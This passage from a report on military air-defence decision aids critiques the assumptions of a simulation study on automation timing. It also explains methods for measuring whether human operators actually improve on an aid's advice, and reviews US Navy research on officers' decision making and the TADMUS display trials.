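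Five of those six steps were the only steps the matrix had rated as moderate or high risk, and the only ones in which a person had to choose or approve anything. After the change, no step was below level 6, so the crew had moved from in the loop to on the loop, even for the launch. Jones and colleagues concluded that defenders would probably have to tolerate more risk to respond in time.

This conflict does not depend on the particular missile. Once a designer has automated the safest steps, little more time can be saved on them, so if the time available shrinks further, the designer has to save time on the steps kept for people. How soon that happens depends on how long people and machines take to complete each step.

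### Where the win rates come from

Jones and colleagues assumed that people working alone had just enough time to deal with the drone. They divided its 58.65 minutes by 17, which gave a person 3.45 minutes for each step, whether issuing an order or choosing an attack. The same division of the DF-17's 1.51 minutes gave the software 0.09 minutes, or about 5 seconds, per step. They used a single curve to set the times for the automation levels in between, such as 0.86 minutes at level 7.

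The win rates follow almost directly from these inputs. The model runs two pairs of steps in parallel, so a crew needs time for only 15 steps in a row, which take people working alone about 52 minutes. The drone's flight time varies by at most 10%, so it never arrives in less than 52.8 minutes, and the crew practically cannot lose.

Full automation needs 15 × 0.09, or 1.35 minutes, for the decision steps, plus about 0.10 minutes (6 seconds) for network messages and the launch. If the DF-17's flight time varies by up to 10% around 1.51 minutes, with values near the middle the most likely, the missile arrives before 1.45 minutes about 18% of the time. In the simulation, the defenders lost 16.5% of the runs. Without the 6-second delay, the software would have won practically every run, as the people did against the drone. The 83.5% of runs the defenders won therefore mostly reflects the size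 of a fixed delay relative to a short flight, and cannot show how well an automated defence would perform.

The paper also tests three different assumptions about how the step times vary. Under each one, success against the DF-17 required software that saved more than about 97% of the time that people take. This threshold follows from the ratio of the two flight times, since 1.51 minutes is 97.4% less than 58.65 minutes. In another test, the "observe" phase had the strongest effect on the total time, which made it a prime candidate for automation. But that phase contains seven of the 17 steps, and every step in the test had the same length.

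Jones and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They say their data and assumptions may explain the high success rates, and they recommend measuring how long people really take, drawing a separate curve for each step, and simulating several threats at once.

### Putting in other times

*Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025) provides some measurements for one of the 17 steps. Volunteers labelled objects on a simulated radar screen as hostile or not by clicking on each object, reading its speed, height, origin and IFF reply, and following a printed decision tree. In preliminary trials, they took 9 to 15 seconds per object on average, whereas Jones and colleagues allowed a person 207 seconds for any step.

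If people took 15 seconds for each of the five steps that the risk matrix kept for them, and the other 12 steps took as long as in the original study, the whole sequence would last about 6.3 minutes, even with no steps in parallel. The DF-21D never arrives in less than 8.7 minutes, so with the automation levels set by risk, the sequence would finish in time in every run. It would still do so if each of the five steps took about 45 seconds. Selecting an attack is harder than following a decision tree and may well take longer than 45 seconds. But the failure of all 1,000 runs depends on the assumption that people need minutes for each step, which nobody had checked.

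The same applies to the machine's times. Five seconds is very slow for software that only has to issue an order, and the weapon assignment calculations described earlier took about half a second for hundreds of targets. If each of the 12 automated steps took half a second against the DF-17, the crew would have about 78 seconds for the other five steps, or nearly 16 seconds each.

The original study is also too optimistic because its model has the weapon fire one second after the order but leaves out the interceptor's flight time. At the speed the study lists for the Navy's SM-2, an interceptor that has to hit the DF-17 at a distance of 20 km must launch while the DF-17 is still about 77 km away. That removes about 22 seconds from the time available and leaves about 11 seconds for each of the five human steps. A crew might manage that on a simple, unambiguous track but would have no time to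 query a headquarters or try to reach a pilot by radio.

The middle case also assumes a missile range that does not match the rest of the study. At the modelled speed, 9.72 minutes corresponds to a flight of 2,000 km, but the study's threat table gives the DF-21D a range of 12,000 km. With that range and the chosen early-warning radar, the defenders would have had about 23 minutes. The automation levels set by risk need roughly 16 minutes according to the study's curve, so they would have succeeded. The shorter range is more realistic, but the example shows that earlier detection can substitute for more automation.

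### A model in which nobody makes a mistake

Jones and colleagues fixed the probabilities of detection and kill at 100%. In their simulation, the software never mistakes an airliner for an attacker, and every interceptor hits. A person has no errors to catch and can only add delay, so more automation always looks like an improvement. The risk matrix includes a concern about mistakes, but the simulation doesn't model them. The second run against the DF-21D shows the time saved by automating the check for friendly forces, but doesn't count any aircraft the defenders might have shot down as a result.

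The model also counts a run as won only if all 17 steps are complete before the threat arrives, including the authorisation of a second attack, which would be unnecessary if the first shot hit. In some of the runs that the defenders lost against the DF-17, the interceptor may therefore have already launched.

The study, subtitled "An Outcome-Oriented Decision Aid", proposes predictive methods for listing and comparing the possible responses. Its simulation, however, treats listing the options and selecting one as just two more durations. It does not predict damage or compare courses of action, so the results cannot show whether a forecast of consequences helps anyone choose better, or how long an operator would need to read one.

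The idea of forecasting consequences came from a wider programme at the school. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence in Support of Decision Superiority* (2019), a project summary, suggested that predictive analytics could become a kind of near-real-time wargame, letting planners ask "what if" questions during the fight. It also pointed out that combat, unlike applications such as finance or air traffic management, involves an adversary. Bonnie Johnson, who advised Jones and colleagues, later addressed that difference with Green and other colleagues in *Game Theory and Prescriptive Analytics for Naval Wargaming Battle Management Aids* (2022). They turned to game theory, in which each side's best choice depends on what the other does. A game-theoretic forecast could allow for an attacker who changes course once the defenders fire, whereas the missiles in the 2020 simulation keep flying straight.

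*Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021) focused on the safety risks of aids for air and missile defence. In *Safety in AI-Enabled Warfare Decision Aids*, a 2022 talk to AI safety researchers, Johnson said that learning systems are supposed to identify the essentials of a situation reliably, but they become more complex and harder to develop as the volume, speed and variety of data grow. A risk matrix that rates 17 steps one at a time does not capture this difficulty well, because an error in the data can affect several steps at once.

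*Reinforcement Learning for decision support in defense and security*, a systematic review of decision aids that learn by trial and error, covered 20 studies, none of which had been tested in the field. It classed 14 as theoretical and six as proofs of concept.

### An operator with too many tracks

A crew that can keep up with one threat may fall behind when ten arrive together. Chen and colleagues and Palmas modelled simultaneous threats but allowed no time for a person to approve the plan. Kaza and colleagues measured how people's performance changes as the load rises. Their volunteers completed 24 two-minute rounds, each with 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects. Anyone who followed the decision tree perfectly would recognise 87% of the hostile objects and mislabel 4.6% of the others.

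A simple rule reproduced the volunteers' results to within ten percentage points. It assumes that a person needs 12 seconds per object, so finishes ten in two minutes, and labels the rest by coin toss. By this rule, a person with 15 objects recognises about 75% of the hostile ones and mislabels about 20% of the others. The software, which used a cruder decision tree, recognised 81% and mislabelled 18%. The person is clearly better than the software with up to ten objects, but worse on both measures with 15.

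This decline looks more general than it is because the program assigned a random label to every object a volunteer did not reach, a rule the researchers chose for convenience. In a real battery, the same overload would let attackers through if the operator were in the loop, and would put friendly aircraft at risk if the operator were on the loop.

The volunteers were also members of the public, with a median age of 26. The researchers excluded the results of 10 of the 28 for completing less than 55% of their tasks, so the remaining results come from the faster 18. Trained operators may well be quicker, but they also have to coordinate with other units and live with the consequences of their decisions.

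Software can also impose its own deadline. In *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026), a simulation of drones and ground vehicles that respond to a threat, a supervisor has to authorise each mission. When authorisation was delayed by 0, 5 or 10 seconds, the mission went ahead in all 20 runs, but with a delay of 20 seconds it never did. This was partly because the software treats evidence for a threat as expired after a set time. A longer expiry time gives the supervisor more time to think, but raises the chance of acting on old information. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* advises designers to base the expiry time on how long people are expected to take as well as how often the sensors report. The delays were assumed, so the experiment places the cutoff between 10 and 20 seconds but does not show how often a real supervisor would miss it.

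An aid can also use up some of the time it is supposed to save. *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant built on OpenAI language models from 2024 with ten people. The participants protected a simulated site against intruders, attacks and false alarms, with either five threats in sequence or 14 that could overlap. The assistant suggested a next step within about 10 seconds and answered questions about it. Its suggestions were credible, but the participants neither responded faster nor achieved better outcomes with it. They made little use of the assistant, and it distracted them, especially when they were busy.

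None of the ten participants had military experience, and a modest benefit could go undetected in such a small group. Current models would also probably give better advice, but operators would still have to read it. Jones and colleagues used a curve on which more automation always means less time, which leaves out the time spent reading.

### Sending people the doubtful tracks

Jones and colleagues divided the work by step, so that a person would check for friendly forces on every track or on none, whereas Kaza and colleagues divided it by track. Their software estimates the probability that each track is hostile, then compares the expected loss from deciding by itself with that from referring the track to a person. The expected loss from referral rises with the number of tracks the person already has. The software refers the tracks for which a person would reduce the expected loss most,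 and stops when further referrals would overload that person.

In the experiment, the penalty was 12 points for missing a hostile object and 8 for mislabelling a harmless one. Suppose the person is as accurate as the decision tree allows. If the software gives an object a 50% chance of being hostile, its best guess loses 4 points on average and the person's decision loses about 1, so referring the object to the person is well worthwhile. At 95%, the software's guess loses 0.4 points on average and the person's decision loses 1.5, so referral would make the result worse. This happens because the person judges the object afresh, without seeing the software's evidence.

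Fourteen volunteers tried this method and a version that referred seven objects to them at random, in rounds of 30 objects. The number of referrals was similar, but choosing them by expected benefit led to clearly lower penalties. In the researchers' simulations, it reduced penalties by at least 15% compared with random referral. A crew could therefore stay involved in the decisions that matter most without having to approve every one.

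The method depends on the software estimating its own uncertainty accurately. The silent track described earlier had a 34% probability of being hostile. With the same penalties, the expected penalty would be about 4.1 points for the software's best guess and about 0.8 for a person's decision, so the track would be near the top of the list for referral. If the software counted the same silence twice, its estimate would rise to 84%. The expected penalty would then appear to be 1.3 points for the software's guess and 1.4 for a person's decision, so the software would label the track hostile without referring it.

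## How to measure whether the operator adds anything to the aid

Referrals and vetoes help only when the person does better than the software, so an evaluation has to measure that difference. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) describes oversight as effective when it reliably reduces the risks a system would otherwise pose. A log in which a person approved every shot is not evidence of effective oversight, because the approvals may have changed nothing.

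### A hundred calls

Suppose an aid labels 100 tracks as friend or foe and gets 90 right. An operator looks at each label and accepts or reverses it.

| | Operator accepts | Operator reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Aid right (90) | 88 | 2 |
| Aid wrong (10) | 8 | 2 |

The operator corrected two of the aid's errors but introduced two new ones, so the team is right on 88 + 2 = 90 tracks, the same number as the aid alone.

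Even if the total number of errors stays the same, the operator may have reduced or increased the harm. Suppose five of the aid's ten errors were friends labelled hostile and five were hostiles labelled friendly, and that hitting a friend is ten times as bad as letting a hostile through. The aid alone then does 55 units of harm. If both of the operator's corrections saved friends and both new errors let hostiles through, the team does 37 units. In the reverse case, it does 73. An evaluation therefore has to count the two types of error separately.

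### Person alone, aid alone, both together

Suppose the same operator, with the same sensors but no labels, would get 85 of the 100 tracks right. A trial comparing crews with and without the aid would show a rise from 85% to 90%, which the developer might call successful teamwork. Testers would have to run the aid alone to see that the software accounts for the whole rise. This takes little effort, because they can feed recorded tracks to the software without a crew.

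Without a person-alone condition, testers who found that the operator added nothing could not tell whether the operator had any useful knowledge to add. If people working alone do little better than guessing, the remedy is better training or better sensors. If they score 85%, they have useful knowledge that is being lost when they work with the aid.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say "yes". *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing people who work with AI, applies it to checking. The "signal" is an error in the advice. A hit is a correction of a wrong label, and a false alarm is a reversal of a right one. In the example, the hit rate *H* is 2/10, or 20%, and the false-alarm rate *F* is 2/90, or 2.2%. Sensitivity and threshold are:

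*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)  and  *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A *d*′ of 0 means an operator cannot tell right labels from wrong ones, and a positive *c* means the operator is reluctant to reverse a label. This operator has a *d*′ of 1.17 and a *c* of 1.43.

The operator is nine times as likely to reverse a wrong label as a right one, and so isn't blindly approving everything. But because right labels are nine times as common as wrong ones, half of the reversals are mistakes.

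For the same reason, an operator who weighs both mistakes equally should reverse a label only when the evidence is at least nine times as likely to appear if the label is wrong as if it is right. Even at that threshold, this operator would raise the team's accuracy to only about 90.4%. Ordering someone with so little sensitivity to be bolder or more cautious can't help much.

In the standard model, someone who scores 85% alone has a *d*′ of about 2.1, which would let the team reach about 93%. The three-point gap between 90% and 93% is a rough measure of the knowledge the team failed to use. This estimate is too high if the operator and the aid rely on the same faulty radar data, because the model assumes their errors are independent.

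An operator can agree with an aid often without showing automation bias. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) notes that an ideal operator uses two thresholds, and needs less evidence to call a track hostile when the aid has already done so. According to *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), measures of accuracy and agreement do not show whether an interface has changed how much evidence people want before they decide. A display that made crews call tracks hostile on weaker evidence could leave accuracy unchanged at 90% while putting more friendly aircraft at risk.

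### Who changed their mind

The operator in the example accepted eight wrong labels. Perhaps they had made the same mistakes themselves, or perhaps they had been right and gave way. To find out, researchers ask for an answer before showing the advice, then let the person revise it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the possible outcomes, which in the example might look like this:

| First answer and advice | Tracks | What the operator then did |
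|---|---|---|
| Both right | 77 | Kept the answer |
| Operator wrong, aid right | 13 | Switched on 11, kept the wrong answer on 2 |
| Operator right, aid wrong | 8 | Kept the right answer on 2, switched on 6 |
| Both wrong | 2 | Kept the answer |

The operator accepted good advice in 11 of the 13 cases where it could help, or 85%, a rate researchers call relative AI reliance. The operator resisted bad advice in 2 of the 8 cases where it could do harm, or 25%, which is relative self-reliance. The operator accepted eight wrong labels in all, and the six that replaced a correct answer are the clearest sign of automation bias.

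*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance in ways like these, 20 of them with the two-step method. That method suits air defence poorly because giving a first answer takes time and makes people think before they see the advice. The review lists "cognitive forcing", which includes techniques of this kind, among the methods that improved reliance. A two-step test may therefore overstate how well a crew will use the aid if, in service, the crew will only press "approve". Testers can instead show the same tracks to matched crews and give advice to only some of them, but this measures the average effect of the advice, not whether it changed any one operator's mind.

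Questionnaires about trust are no substitute for measuring whether the operator adds anything to the aid. Raees and Papangelis point out that people can express high trust in a system just because it agrees with them.

### Time, workload and awareness

Average decision time can mislead, because decision time matters only relative to the time budget. One crew might take 20 seconds on every track, while another takes 10 seconds on nine tracks and 110 on the tenth. Both average 20 seconds, but with a budget of 26 seconds the second crew misses one deadline in ten. Testers should report the share of late decisions and what the system did when the deadline passed. Very fast approvals are also informative, because an operator who approves a recommendation in one second has not checked a display that takes ten seconds to read.

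Testers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). Operators rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, usually on scales from 0 to 100. A lower score may mean that the aid has removed tedious work or that the operator has stopped checking its advice. Testers can't tell which from the ratings alone, so they also have to check how often the operator catches wrong advice.

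SAGAT, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, tests what operators know. The testers freeze the simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask, for example, where the nearest unidentified track is, whether it is closing, and which track will come into range next. They compare the answers with the simulation's own record. The method can't work in a real engagement, and the pause relieves the pressure the test is meant to create. But it can detect a loss of awareness while the aid is still right and the operators' decisions still look good.

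### Planting errors

An aid that is right 99% of the time makes about one error in a session of 100 calls, so testers learn almost nothing about the operator from such a session. They therefore plant errors at points they have chosen. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in emergency medicine that used a simulated aid for this reason. In the experiment, 35 medical professionals had a limited time to decide on treatment in 12 invented cases, with no aid, with a summary of information, or with a summary and a recommendation that was occasionally wrong. They did better with recommendations than with no aid, which shows that the aid helped them but does not show that they improved on the aid.

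A handful of planted errors is too few to measure how well an operator catches them. If an operator catches 2 out of 10, as in the example, the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate runs from about 3% to 56%. An operator who catches both of two errors has a hit rate of 100%, which makes *d*′ infinite. The usual correction adds half a hit and one trial, giving 2.5/3, or 83%. This makes the formula usable, but the estimate still rests on only two errors.

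The choice of errors matters as well. A fair set for air defence would include:

- a friend labelled hostile, with flight data that point the other way
- an attacker for which the aid raises no alert
- a recommendation with a wrong forecast, such as too many interceptors left
- correct advice that looks odd, so that operators can't score well by reversing anything unusual

The operator must also be able to discover each error in the time available. If nothing on the console contradicts a wrong label, the display or the sensors are at fault when the operator misses it.

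A less obvious drawback of planted errors is that they make errors common. An operator with a *d*′ of 2.5 who weighs missed errors and reversed correct labels equally, and always uses the best threshold, catches about 64% of the errors when one label in ten is wrong. When one in 1,000 is wrong, the same operator catches only about 7%, because almost every suspicion is now a false alarm. This calculation assumes no boredom or laziness. To justify keeping the threshold used at one in ten, missing an error would have to be 111 times as bad as reversing a correct label. A catch rate from a test full of errors therefore can't be assumed to hold in service, and testers should vary the error rate and report *d*′ as well.

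### The rule of three

If each decision has a probability *p* of ending in a wrongful shot, the probability of no wrongful shots in *n* independent decisions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a *p* of about 3/*n*. So *n* trials without a wrongful shot show, at 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 3/*n*. For 100 trials, that limit is 3%. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials with no wrongful shots, or about 4,700 with one. A team whose true rate is a tenth of that limit still has about a one in four chance of at least one wrongful shot in 3,000 trials.

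At a minute each, 3,000 decisions take 50 hours at a console, which is feasible. Making them independent is harder. If decisions by the same crew have a correlation of just 0.01, three crews making 1,000 decisions each provide about as much evidence as 270 independent decisions, while 300 crews making ten each provide about as much as 2,750. Replaying the same few scenarios reduces the evidence in the same way.

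Only trials in which the aid's recommendation is wrong can show how often operators miss its errors. To show that operators miss fewer than 1% of wrong recommendations, testers need to plant about 300 of them, and operators must catch every one. If one recommendation in 20 is wrong, the test requires about 6,000 decisions.

Software updates may also restart the count of clean trials. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that a January 2026 Pentagon strategy requires the department to adopt leading commercial AI models within 30 days of release. An aid built on such a model would need 100 clean trials a day to reach 3,000 in that time.

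### How far a test resembles combat

Three thousand simulator trials without an error establish a failure rate for the simulator, which may not match the rate in real operations. Nobody dies in a simulator, so people may check the aid's advice more calmly or care less, and it is hard to say which way this biases the result. Participants who know that the study concerns wrong advice will look for it. An afternoon's session also cannot reproduce the effect of weeks in which the aid has been right.

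Most of the research tests people unlike the operators who would use the aid. Of the 22 experiments Raees and Papangelis examined, 20 used novices, mainly members of the public or online workers. Unlike novices, a trained crew knows what normal traffic looks like, but it may also have learned to defer to the machine. Testing only the best crews would also be unrepresentative. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises testers to assess training on representative personnel, not on engineers, contractors or "golden" crews.

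An aid may give unrealistically good advice if developers test it on tracks like those it learned from. The operator then sees few errors, and mostly easy ones. Testers can add a new type of drone, jamming or a different mix of friends and attackers, but they can't add an enemy tactic that nobody has seen. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) cautions that technical measures of an AI system may not reflect its performance in operations.

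### What current guidance requires

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) is the main American rule for realistic testing of military AI, and it covers missile defence. Testers must evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, and whether they recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm. Testers must also withhold a set of test data from the developers and include cases unlike the training data. The manual does not specify how many trials to run. It excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI, so it does not cover the trained interceptor planner or the language-model planner described earlier.

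The 2025 guidebook recommends measuring operators' awareness with more than their own reports, measuring their workload in both normal and abnormal conditions, and checking whether their trust in the system matches its actual performance. It also recommends checking whether crews still understand the display when their workload suddenly rises. CSET recommends continuing such checks after delivery, by examining operators involved in lethal operations and regularly certifying their units.

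A Pentagon request to industry in March 2026 is more explicit about the three-way comparison than either document. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) reports that the department wanted a general test system for AI that shows whether people and AI together achieve better results than either alone. *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (DefenseScoop, 2026) adds that the system should let experts assess workload and performance in all three conditions, and simulate stress and failing networks. This was a request for proposals and does not oblige any air defence programme to run the comparison.

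In its *2025 Annual Report*, the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) promised to overhaul its policy, guidance and manuals. Kane and Chaudhry report that a board created under the January strategy can waive testing requirements that are not set by statute. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found that staff cuts had reduced the test office's capacity to oversee the 173 weapon programmes on its list. Some of the remaining staff had to oversee programmes outside their expertise, and they told the auditors that weapons with undocumented shortcomings were now more likely to reach crews.

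## Studies of air defence crews and trials of displays built for them

From the late 1980s, psychologists working for the US Navy studied serving officers, whereas most experiments on how people use AI advice test novices. The psychologists interviewed officers about real incidents and tested new displays with them in simulators. They found that experienced officers usually decide how to respond by working out what a track is doing, and seldom compare options. Displays based on this finding helped crews notice threats sooner, but the trials hardly tested whether officers would notice when the display was wrong.

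### How experienced officers decide

For *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*, Kaempf, Miller and Wolf (1993) interviewed 31 experienced operators of Aegis, the radar and weapons system on the Navy's air defence cruisers. The operators described 14 real incidents involving 183 decisions, of which 103 were about what was happening and 80 were about what to do.

Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, report that officers made about 87% of their assessments by feature matching, or recognising a situation as similar to one they had met before. They made the other 13% by building a story to explain facts that were incomplete or seemed to conflict. They chose 95% of their actions by recognition and compared several options for the other 5%, about four of the 80 decisions.

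Only 20 of those 80 decisions were meant to settle the incident. The others were meant to get more information (14), manage resources (22) or put the ship in a better position (24). An aid that only advised whether to fire would have been little help with most of these decisions.

This way of deciding is called recognition-primed decision making. The psychologist Gary Klein developed the model from interviews with fire commanders, who made more than 80% of their decisions in under a minute. According to Klein's *Making Decisions in Natural Environments* (1997), someone who recognises a situation knows which goals are realistic, which cues matter, what should happen next and what the usual response is. If something unexpected happens, they look for a better explanation. If the stakes are high, they imagine carrying out the response and look for problems. They fix any they find, or drop the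 response and consider the next most usual one. They take the first option that works, even if a better one exists.

Klein (1993), in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, describes a 1988 incident in the Persian Gulf. An Aegis cruiser was escorting an unarmed flagship when two Iranian F-4 fighters took off and began to circle, coming closer with each circuit. The leading fighter then locked its fire control radar onto one of the ships, which counted as a hostile act and would have justified the commander in firing.

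The commander tried to imagine the flight as an attack but could not find a plausible explanation. The commander reasoned that pilots about to attack would not fly in plain view with their radars on, especially when Iran was having trouble maintaining those radars and normally used them sparingly. Harassment, however, would explain all of the pilots' behaviour. The commander sent radio warnings, broke the radar locks, told the crew which manoeuvres would suggest a missile launch, and set a minimum distance at which the ship would fire. The electronic warfare coordinator considered firing chaff, metal strips that decoy missiles, but realised that it might send a missile towards the flagship. The fighters eventually left.

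The commander's story was a way of estimating the probability that the track was hostile, which is needed to apply the firing threshold derived earlier. Klein argues that a formal analysis, with a probability for each hypothesis and a value for each outcome, is irrelevant to what the commander was doing and often gets in the way, but the story and the analysis serve different purposes. The story relied on knowledge about Iranian maintenance that a program using only radar data would not have had. Officers can add most to an aid's advice when they have knowledge like this that the aid lacks.

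The interviews can't show how often recognition goes wrong. They depend on what people remember, and someone who weighed two options for a few seconds may not remember doing so. Klein (1997) explains that researchers in this field treat experts' strategies as the standard because they study tasks with no right answer. Klein accepts that nobody can say whether holding fire was right, even in the F-4 incident.

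The findings raise a problem for outcome-oriented recommendations, because a table of five options with their predicted losses requires a comparison that officers rarely made in practice. They may have avoided it only because working out the outcomes by hand took too long, in which case a table could help. A single recommendation is closer to how they already work, since they can imagine carrying it out and look for problems. But that check depends on how well they understand the situation, and an officer who has left identification to the software may have no expectations about the track that its behaviour could contradict.

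### What makes a track look threatening

Liebhaber and Feher, in *Air Threat Assessment*, summarise studies of which cues naval officers use to judge an aircraft. The participants had spent an average of three and a half years at sea in air defence roles. The researchers found 18 cues, of which participants typically used between six and 13 for any one aircraft. The six most important, in order, were:

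1. where the aircraft came from
2. its IFF reply
3. intelligence reports
4. its altitude
5. how close it was to a commercial air route
6. its radar emissions

Participants began by guessing the type of aircraft, such as an airliner or a military jet. Each type had a template, which consisted of the cues to check and the values to expect. The better an aircraft fitted its template, the lower its threat rating. A single unexpected value in one of the six main cues was often enough to change the rating. The number of cues a participant checked did not affect it.

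The researchers found no sign that participants switched templates when the data conflicted with their first guess. Participants fitted the conflicting data into the template they already had, and in about 36% of such cases they gave an explanation for it. An officer who has decided that a track is an airliner might attribute an unexpected descent to bad weather. The studies did not examine how people choose a template. If a machine's label can determine that choice, a wrong label at the start would be much harder to correct than one that appeared after the officer had formed a view.

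The Navy paper *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison) cites a 1993 study in which trained naval air defence personnel showed several biases on tasks from their normal duties. One was confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. This is evidence against the view of Klein (1997), who plays down research on such biases because its findings do not seem to hold outside the laboratory. Experience lets officers recognise a situation quickly, but it doesn't seem to make them drop a wrong first impression.

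Liebhaber and Feher also describe an algorithm that imitates the officers. It checks the six main cues, moves on to others only if it finds something unexpected, and raises or lowers a threat rating on a scale from 1 to 7. For an aircraft near the coast, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 to the rating and 500 knots adds 1.8. The algorithm's ratings correlated at 0.71 with those of 17 experienced participants. However, the reported significance level implies, for a standard test, that the comparison used only about ten data points, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9.

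Using agreement as the test has a more basic problem. The algorithm was meant to rank tracks much as people do, which makes its ranking easy for a crew to follow. But if it uses the same few cues as the officers, it will tend to make the same mistakes, and its agreement would then reassure an officer who is wrong. An aid that uses different evidence is more likely to catch the officer's errors, but is harder for the officer to check.

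The officers wanted threat ratings as "high", "medium" or "low", with graphics, because they thought numbers made the ratings look more precise than they were. Their preference conflicts with the earlier point that nobody can weigh a "high" against the harm of hitting a friend. Liebhaber and Feher's proposed display shows the words and the evidence behind them. A bar beside each cue shows how far that cue raised or lowered the rating, so an officer could see, for example, when a "high" depended almost entirely on altitude. They had not yet tested the display with users.

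### The TADMUS display

The US Navy began its Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988. Its researchers also considered the opposite error, because the commander of USS Stark had judged an incoming aircraft harmless and lost sailors when it attacked.

Researchers started by finding out what went wrong with existing equipment. Six pairs of officers worked through four scenarios of about 25 minutes each. Each pair consisted of a ship's commanding officer and a tactical action officer, who runs the battle under the commander. Each scenario had 11 to 14 tracks of interest among many others. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) lists the typical errors. Officers confused track 7003 with track 7033, remembered a descending aircraft as climbing,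 and attributed one track's actions to another. Some kept their first assessment throughout the scenario regardless of new information. According to Hutchins and colleagues, most errors were omissions, such as failing to take defensive measures.

Many of these errors came from overloaded memory. The existing consoles showed the current altitude as a number, so an officer could notice a dive only by remembering that the aircraft had been at 14,000 feet a minute earlier and was now at 10,000, while following several other tracks. The prototype display therefore turned numbers into pictures and kept a history of each track. It had six parts:

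| Part | What it showed | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Track summary | Bearing, range, course, speed and altitude, with the software's verdict of threat or non-threat | Data that were slow to read |
| Track history | The track's path in height and range, with the reach of its weapons and the ship's | Forgetting earlier values |
| Response manager | The earliest and latest point for each pre-planned action | Missed actions |
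| Basis for assessment | Evidence for and against the verdict, and the assumptions behind it | Sticking to a first impression |
| Comparison to norms | Coloured squares showing which of eight values fitted a known threat | Matching a track to a known pattern |
| Priority list and alerts | The most urgent tracks and the latest events | Fixing on one track |

The "basis for assessment" panel is the part most relevant to catching the software's errors. It listed the evidence for and against the verdict, and the assumptions an officer would have to make to accept it. For instance, to treat a track as a threat, an officer might have to assume that it was carrying a weapon. Seeing that assumption on the screen could prompt the officer to send a friendly aircraft to look. The panel also showed what information was missing, which is easy to overlook when an officer sees only the data that exist.

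Hutchins and colleagues call this a status display, which shows people what is happening and why, as opposed to a command display, which shows them what to do. They chose it because an officer given only an order to fire would have to work backwards to find the reasons for it. The distinction was not absolute, because the response manager prompted the crew to take particular actions, although it also showed why each one was due. The display did not predict damage or the number of interceptors left, so it was not outcome-oriented.

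A later experiment on a different task supports showing the situation before the advice. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, asked online volunteers to decide whether a probe should land on Mars. Those who saw information about weather, satellites and the angle of entry before the AI's advice made better judgements and were better at telling when the advice was wrong. However, they had no time limit, and a crew with 26 seconds may not be able to study the situation first.

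### What happened in the simulator

Morrison and colleagues tested an early version of the display with eight expert teams. Each team played two scenarios with its usual equipment alone and two with the new display added, for a total of 32 runs. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour either condition. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions near a coast, with many tracks, little time and much ambiguity about who was hostile.

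At set points in the scenario, the researchers asked each team which tracks mattered most and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. Teams with the display named significantly more of the critical tracks early and midway through. There was no difference by the late stage, perhaps because the dangerous tracks had become obvious. The display therefore helped teams spot threats sooner, which gives an officer more options.

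The teams were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. Part of the reason may be that the response manager listed the actions required by the rules of engagement, and the experts marked the teams against those same rules. A reminder that prevents omissions is useful, but this improvement doesn't show that the officers had become better at telling friends from enemies.

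To show that, Morrison and colleagues would also have needed to report how often teams took defensive action against harmless tracks. They did not, so the teams may simply have become more willing to act. The display did not make them warn threatening tracks or illuminate them with radar more often, which is some evidence against a general increase in aggression. But several of the experts thought those actions could be inappropriate in the scenarios.

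Crews talked less when they had the display, mainly because they no longer had to ask each other for basic data. They made fewer requests for clarification about speed, altitude or electronic emissions, which the display showed. Requests about where a track was on the map did not fall, and the display was not linked to the map. This pattern is good evidence that crews used the display. Less talk may also let errors go unnoticed, since repeating a number aloud gives others a chance to hear that it is wrong. The trial did not measure whether this happened.

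The statistical evidence is weaker than one would expect from 32 runs. The test of how often crews exchanged data used 16 pairs of observations from only eight teams, so the pairs were not independent. The result only just passed the usual threshold for significance.

The officers rated the display's usefulness at 5.97 out of 7 on average. They rated the basis for assessment highly for avoiding attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft. But they spent more of their time on the top half of the display, which held the track summary, track history and response manager. The evidence panel was in the bottom half. Morrison and colleagues could not measure the effect of each part separately, so the case for the panel rests on the officers' opinion of it. The comparison to norms was unpopular, and the designers dropped it from the next version.

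Morrison and colleagues also do not report planting any errors in the software's verdicts, so the trial does not show whether crews would have noticed a friend wrongly labelled as a threat. The officers had only just learned to use the display, so they had little time to become complacent.

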